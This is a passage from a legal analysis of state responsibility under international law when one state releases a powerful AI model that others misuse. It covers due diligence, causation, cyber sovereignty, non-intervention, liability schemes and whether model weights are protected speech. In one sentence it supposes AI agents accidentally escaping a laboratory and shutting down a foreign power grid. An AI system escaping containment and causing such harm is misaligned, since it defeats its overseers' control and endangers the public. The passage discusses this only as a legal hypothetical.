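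The problem of substitutes arises again with factual causation. The gang might have used another model, so B may be unable to show that A's restraint would have saved anyone. The ICJ dealt with a similar difficulty in 2007, in Bosnia's case against Serbia. It held that Serbia had breached its duty to try to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica. Serbia could not defend itself by arguing that its efforts would have failed, partly because several states acting together might have succeeded. But the Court awarded no money for this breach, because it could not conclude that action by Serbia would have prevented the genocide.

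That case concerned a treaty on genocide, but the climate opinion quotes it on the general meaning of due diligence. If the same approach applied to AI, the existence of a substitute would not excuse A for doing nothing. But because of the substitute, B would probably win a declaration that A had broken the law and little or no compensation.

### What diligence would require of A

Due diligence would probably not require A to forbid the release. The 2025 opinion refers to legislation, administrative procedures, enforcement and vigilance over private companies. It also refers to assessing risks and, where necessary, notifying and consulting other states. The Commission's articles would also require the government to authorise a hazardous activity in advance. They give the affected state a right to take part in managing the risk, but no veto over the activity.

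A could therefore meet the standard by requiring tests of the most capable models, telling B what the tests found, and giving hospitals some time to install repairs. Benvenisti's theory recommends much the same steps, but under this standard failing to take them would be unlawful. A would be in a weaker legal position if it had no procedure for reviewing releases than if it had reviewed this one carefully and made a mistake.

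Luo (2026) proposes that states carry out their duties by regulating companies that provide computing power and cloud services. These companies can identify customers, keep records and restrict access. Their obligations would grow with the severity of the risk and with how much they know about it and can control it. Neither this approach nor a licence for data centres would cover a smaller model that a gang runs on its own computer.

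It is uncertain whether the duty covers AI. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* says that international law "arguably" requires states to take care over AI agents developed on their territory, including when criminals misuse them. It also notes that states are usually responsible only for foreseeable harm, and that an agent's actions may not be foreseeable.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) go further, arguing in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states already have an obligation to regulate AI because it could cause human extinction. They base this on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible damage. Four months later, the ICJ treated precaution as a guide to what diligence requires, which gives the argument some support but falls short of an independent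 duty to act.

Foreigners would also find it hard to base claims on the right to life. The UN's Human Rights Committee believes that states must consider the foreseeable effects of companies on lives abroad. But in 2024 the European Court of Human Rights rejected a climate complaint by young Portuguese people against other European governments because the complainants were not within those governments' jurisdiction.

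### The limit of physical consequences

The 2001 articles, the most detailed rules on preventing cross-border harm, would probably not cover the release because they apply only to activities that risk causing harm "through their physical consequences". The Commission explains that the activity itself must have a physical quality and that the harm must follow from that quality. For example, the articles cover the risk that a stockpile of weapons will explode by accident, but not the risk that someone will use the weapons in a war.

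Publishing a hacking model is more like the second case, because the harm depends on somebody's decision to use the model, even if patients then die. If AI agents accidentally escaped a laboratory and shut down a foreign power grid, that would be closer to the exploding stockpile, because no outsider would have chosen to attack. A lawyer could argue that the signals that switched off the grid were physical. That argument would be much harder to make about agents that only copied data, since they might not physically affect any person or object.

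The loss of a policy option is even more clearly outside the articles. They define "harm" as harm to people, property or the environment, and the Commission deliberately excluded the effects of monetary, socio-economic and similar policies. If B gives up its testing rules because laboratories are moving to A, B has no claim under the articles. Nor does it have a claim if it can no longer delay a capability, unless injury or damage follows.

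*Assessing the Duty to Prevent Environmental Harm Through Tax Policies* (Hongler and Cozac, 2026) examines whether the no-harm duty can extend to a government's tax decisions. If it can, a policy could be the unlawful cause of harm, just as a factory can, but the harm would still be environmental. B needs the loss of a policy to count as the harm.

A release outside the 2001 articles may still be unlawful. The International Law Commission limited the articles to physical consequences to keep the subject manageable, but the Corfu Channel rule has no such limit. The articles are also not a treaty. The United Nations General Assembly only "took note" of them, and the Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* listed no UN treaty based on them as of 2015.

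### Due diligence and sovereignty in cyberspace

Governments agree that international law applies to cyber operations but disagree about whether it includes a duty of due diligence. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), which a group of experts wrote at the invitation of a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia, treats this duty as binding. So do France, Germany, Japan, Costa Rica and at least nine other states. Britain and Israel are among those that see too little evidence that states accept it in practice. Some scholars think older duties of protection apply online anyway, so nobody has to prove that a special cyber rule exists.

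B would gain little even if the Manual were right. Its version of the duty mainly requires a state to end cyber operations that it knows are under way from its territory or through its networks. The Manual reports that most of its experts rejected a general duty to prevent operations that nobody has yet planned. C would therefore have to act against the gang once it knew about the attack, but A's part was over when the company published the weights, perhaps months earlier.

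The rule of sovereignty is also in dispute. Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, describes three camps:

| Position | Who holds it | When a state's cyber operation violates sovereignty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict | France, the African Union | Whenever it enters a computer system in another state without permission |
| Based on effects | The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, most Western states | If it causes physical damage or loss of function, or interferes with government functions |
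| Preserving freedom to operate | Britain, the United States | Britain doesn't accept that sovereignty is a separate rule here, and the United States avoids a clear position |

Kurosaki thinks customary law is moving towards the strict view, and AI will speed this up because powerful states now have model weights they want to protect. Spies can copy weights without damaging anything, so the theft would be lawful under the effects-based view and hard to challenge under Britain's view. Such theft matters to third countries too, because a thief who published the weights would turn a hosted model into an open one.

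Even the strict view doesn't make A's policy unlawful, because publishing a model doesn't involve entering anyone's computers. If C's intelligence service used the model to break into a ministry in B, C would have violated B's sovereignty, not A. In *Duties Owed*, Walton proposes applying liability for cross-border harm to less severe state-sponsored cyberattacks. That would help B against C, but not against A if A didn't sponsor the attack.

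### Pressure on another state's choices

The prohibition on intervention comes closest to protecting a state's policy options directly. In a 1986 case that Nicaragua brought against the United States, the International Court of Justice held that a state may not use coercion over matters another state is entitled to decide freely, such as its economic system and foreign policy. A state's rules on AI would normally be among these matters.

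B's difficulty is that the prohibition requires coercion. Kurosaki explains that stealing model weights deprives a state of a strategic asset without compelling its government to decide anything differently, so even Britain's broad reading of the prohibition doesn't cover it. An ordinary release isn't covered either, because A has not demanded that B do anything, even though the company's publication leaves B unable to delay the capability. Competitive pressure also usually involves no demand.

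A claim that the American order of June 2026 coerced Britain or the EU by cutting off access would be weaker than a complaint Nicaragua lost against the United States. The order lasted 18 days and made no demand on either of them. In Nicaragua's case, the United States had ended its aid, cut the country's sugar quota by 90 per cent and then imposed a trade embargo. The International Court of Justice did not regard these measures as a breach of the customary rule against intervention.

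The answer could change if A threatened to withdraw hosted models unless B repealed its privacy law. A would then be pressuring B over a choice that belongs to B, and the pressure would be more serious if B's hospitals could not function without the models. Even then, the sugar quota precedent would weaken B's case.

Thus, neither the rule on cross-border harm nor the rule on intervention usually covers a lost option. The first can cover unintended effects, but only if they do damage, and the second protects choices only from coercion. A treaty could provide the missing protection. Nicaragua did win its complaint about the embargo under a 1956 treaty of friendship with the United States, and B could likewise negotiate a right to notice before a release or a withdrawal.

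### Insurance and compensation

B may have no court that can hear these claims. The ICJ can decide a dispute only if both states have consented, and neither the United States nor China accepts its general jurisdiction. B could respond with countermeasures, such as suspending an obligation it owes to A, but a small state that relies on A's hosted models might be afraid to do so.

Victims can also get money through compensation schemes, without proving that a state broke the law. Tran examines several that might serve as models for AI. The most developed covers nuclear accidents. Under the Paris Convention of 1960 and its later amendments, the operator of a reactor is liable even if it was not careless, and all claims go to that operator. The operator's insurance pays first and has to cover at least €700 million. The state where the reactor is located then adds at least €500 million, and the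 member states together add at least another €300 million. At those minimum amounts, an accident that did €2 billion of damage would leave €500 million uncovered.

Tran doubts that this would transfer easily to AI. Governments would have to agree on what counts as an AI incident, and poorer countries might be unable to afford the minimum cover. It is also unclear who would count as the operator. The company that adapts an open model may be a start-up with few assets, while the original developer may know nothing about the product. Strict liability could discourage useful development, and sending all claims to one company can let a careless company elsewhere in the chain escape liability.

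Reactor operators have to pay for accidents because they are best placed to prevent them. The same reasoning applies to the provider of a hosted model. The publisher of an open model is in that position only until release, so strict liability would influence its decision to publish but could do little to make it more careful afterwards.

The scheme for Covid-19 vaccines was simpler. This international programme paid people injured by the vaccines, regardless of who was at fault, and operated even in conflict zones and countries with weak courts. Something similar could help patients in B whose government can't identify the attackers or the model they used. One objection is that taxpayers would cover a private company's risks. Another, raised by Tran, is that such a scheme could encourage carelessness.

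Environmental damage is a less encouraging model. Tran notes that private insurers cope badly with harm that is slow, widespread and hard to attribute, and that states then disagree about who should pay. Rivalry between the United States and China would make it harder to agree on who pays for harm from AI. Incomplete membership also limits the nuclear treaties. China has reactors but joined neither the Paris system nor the parallel one under the Vienna Convention. Until the late 1980s the two systems operated separately, so an accident in a country that belonged to one did not automatically create liability for damage in a country that belonged to the other.

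A country could instead change its own liability law. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, would make the developers of the most powerful models strictly liable for catastrophes. How useful such a law would be to B would depend on whether A's courts accepted claims by foreign victims, and it would not cover most ordinary attacks.

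### When publishing may be protected speech

Domestic law may also limit what the releasing state can do. In the United States, the First Amendment restricts the government's power to stop people from publishing. In encryption disputes in the 1990s and 2000, two federal appeals courts held that computer source code can be protected speech, although one withdrew its decision for a rehearing that never took place.

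Model weights are harder to classify as speech than source code is. People write source code partly for others to read, while training produces weights as billions of numbers that nobody can read directly. But researchers publish weights so that others can study and build on them, which is a common reason for publishing anything. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) concludes that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections.

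The US Supreme Court required such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship. It held that a censor must decide quickly, go to court to enforce a ban, and bear the burden of proof there. A similar procedure for model weights would let a government hold back a hacking model for a few weeks while it gathered evidence, but not delay a translation model indefinitely because officials were uneasy about it.

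Under international law, a state generally can't use its constitution as an excuse for breaking an obligation, just as Britain couldn't rely on its own law in the *Alabama* arbitration. But due diligence only requires a state to use the means reasonably available to it, and amending the US Constitution is far harder than amending a statute on shipbuilding. A court might therefore expect the United States to do what its Constitution allows, such as warning other governments and helping them repair their software.

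The main UN treaty on civil rights also protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information "regardless of frontiers". It permits restrictions that are necessary for purposes such as national security, public order or the rights of others. If model weights count as information, both governments would have to respect the interest of a researcher in B who wants to download A's model, even while B's health ministry was asking A to stop the release.
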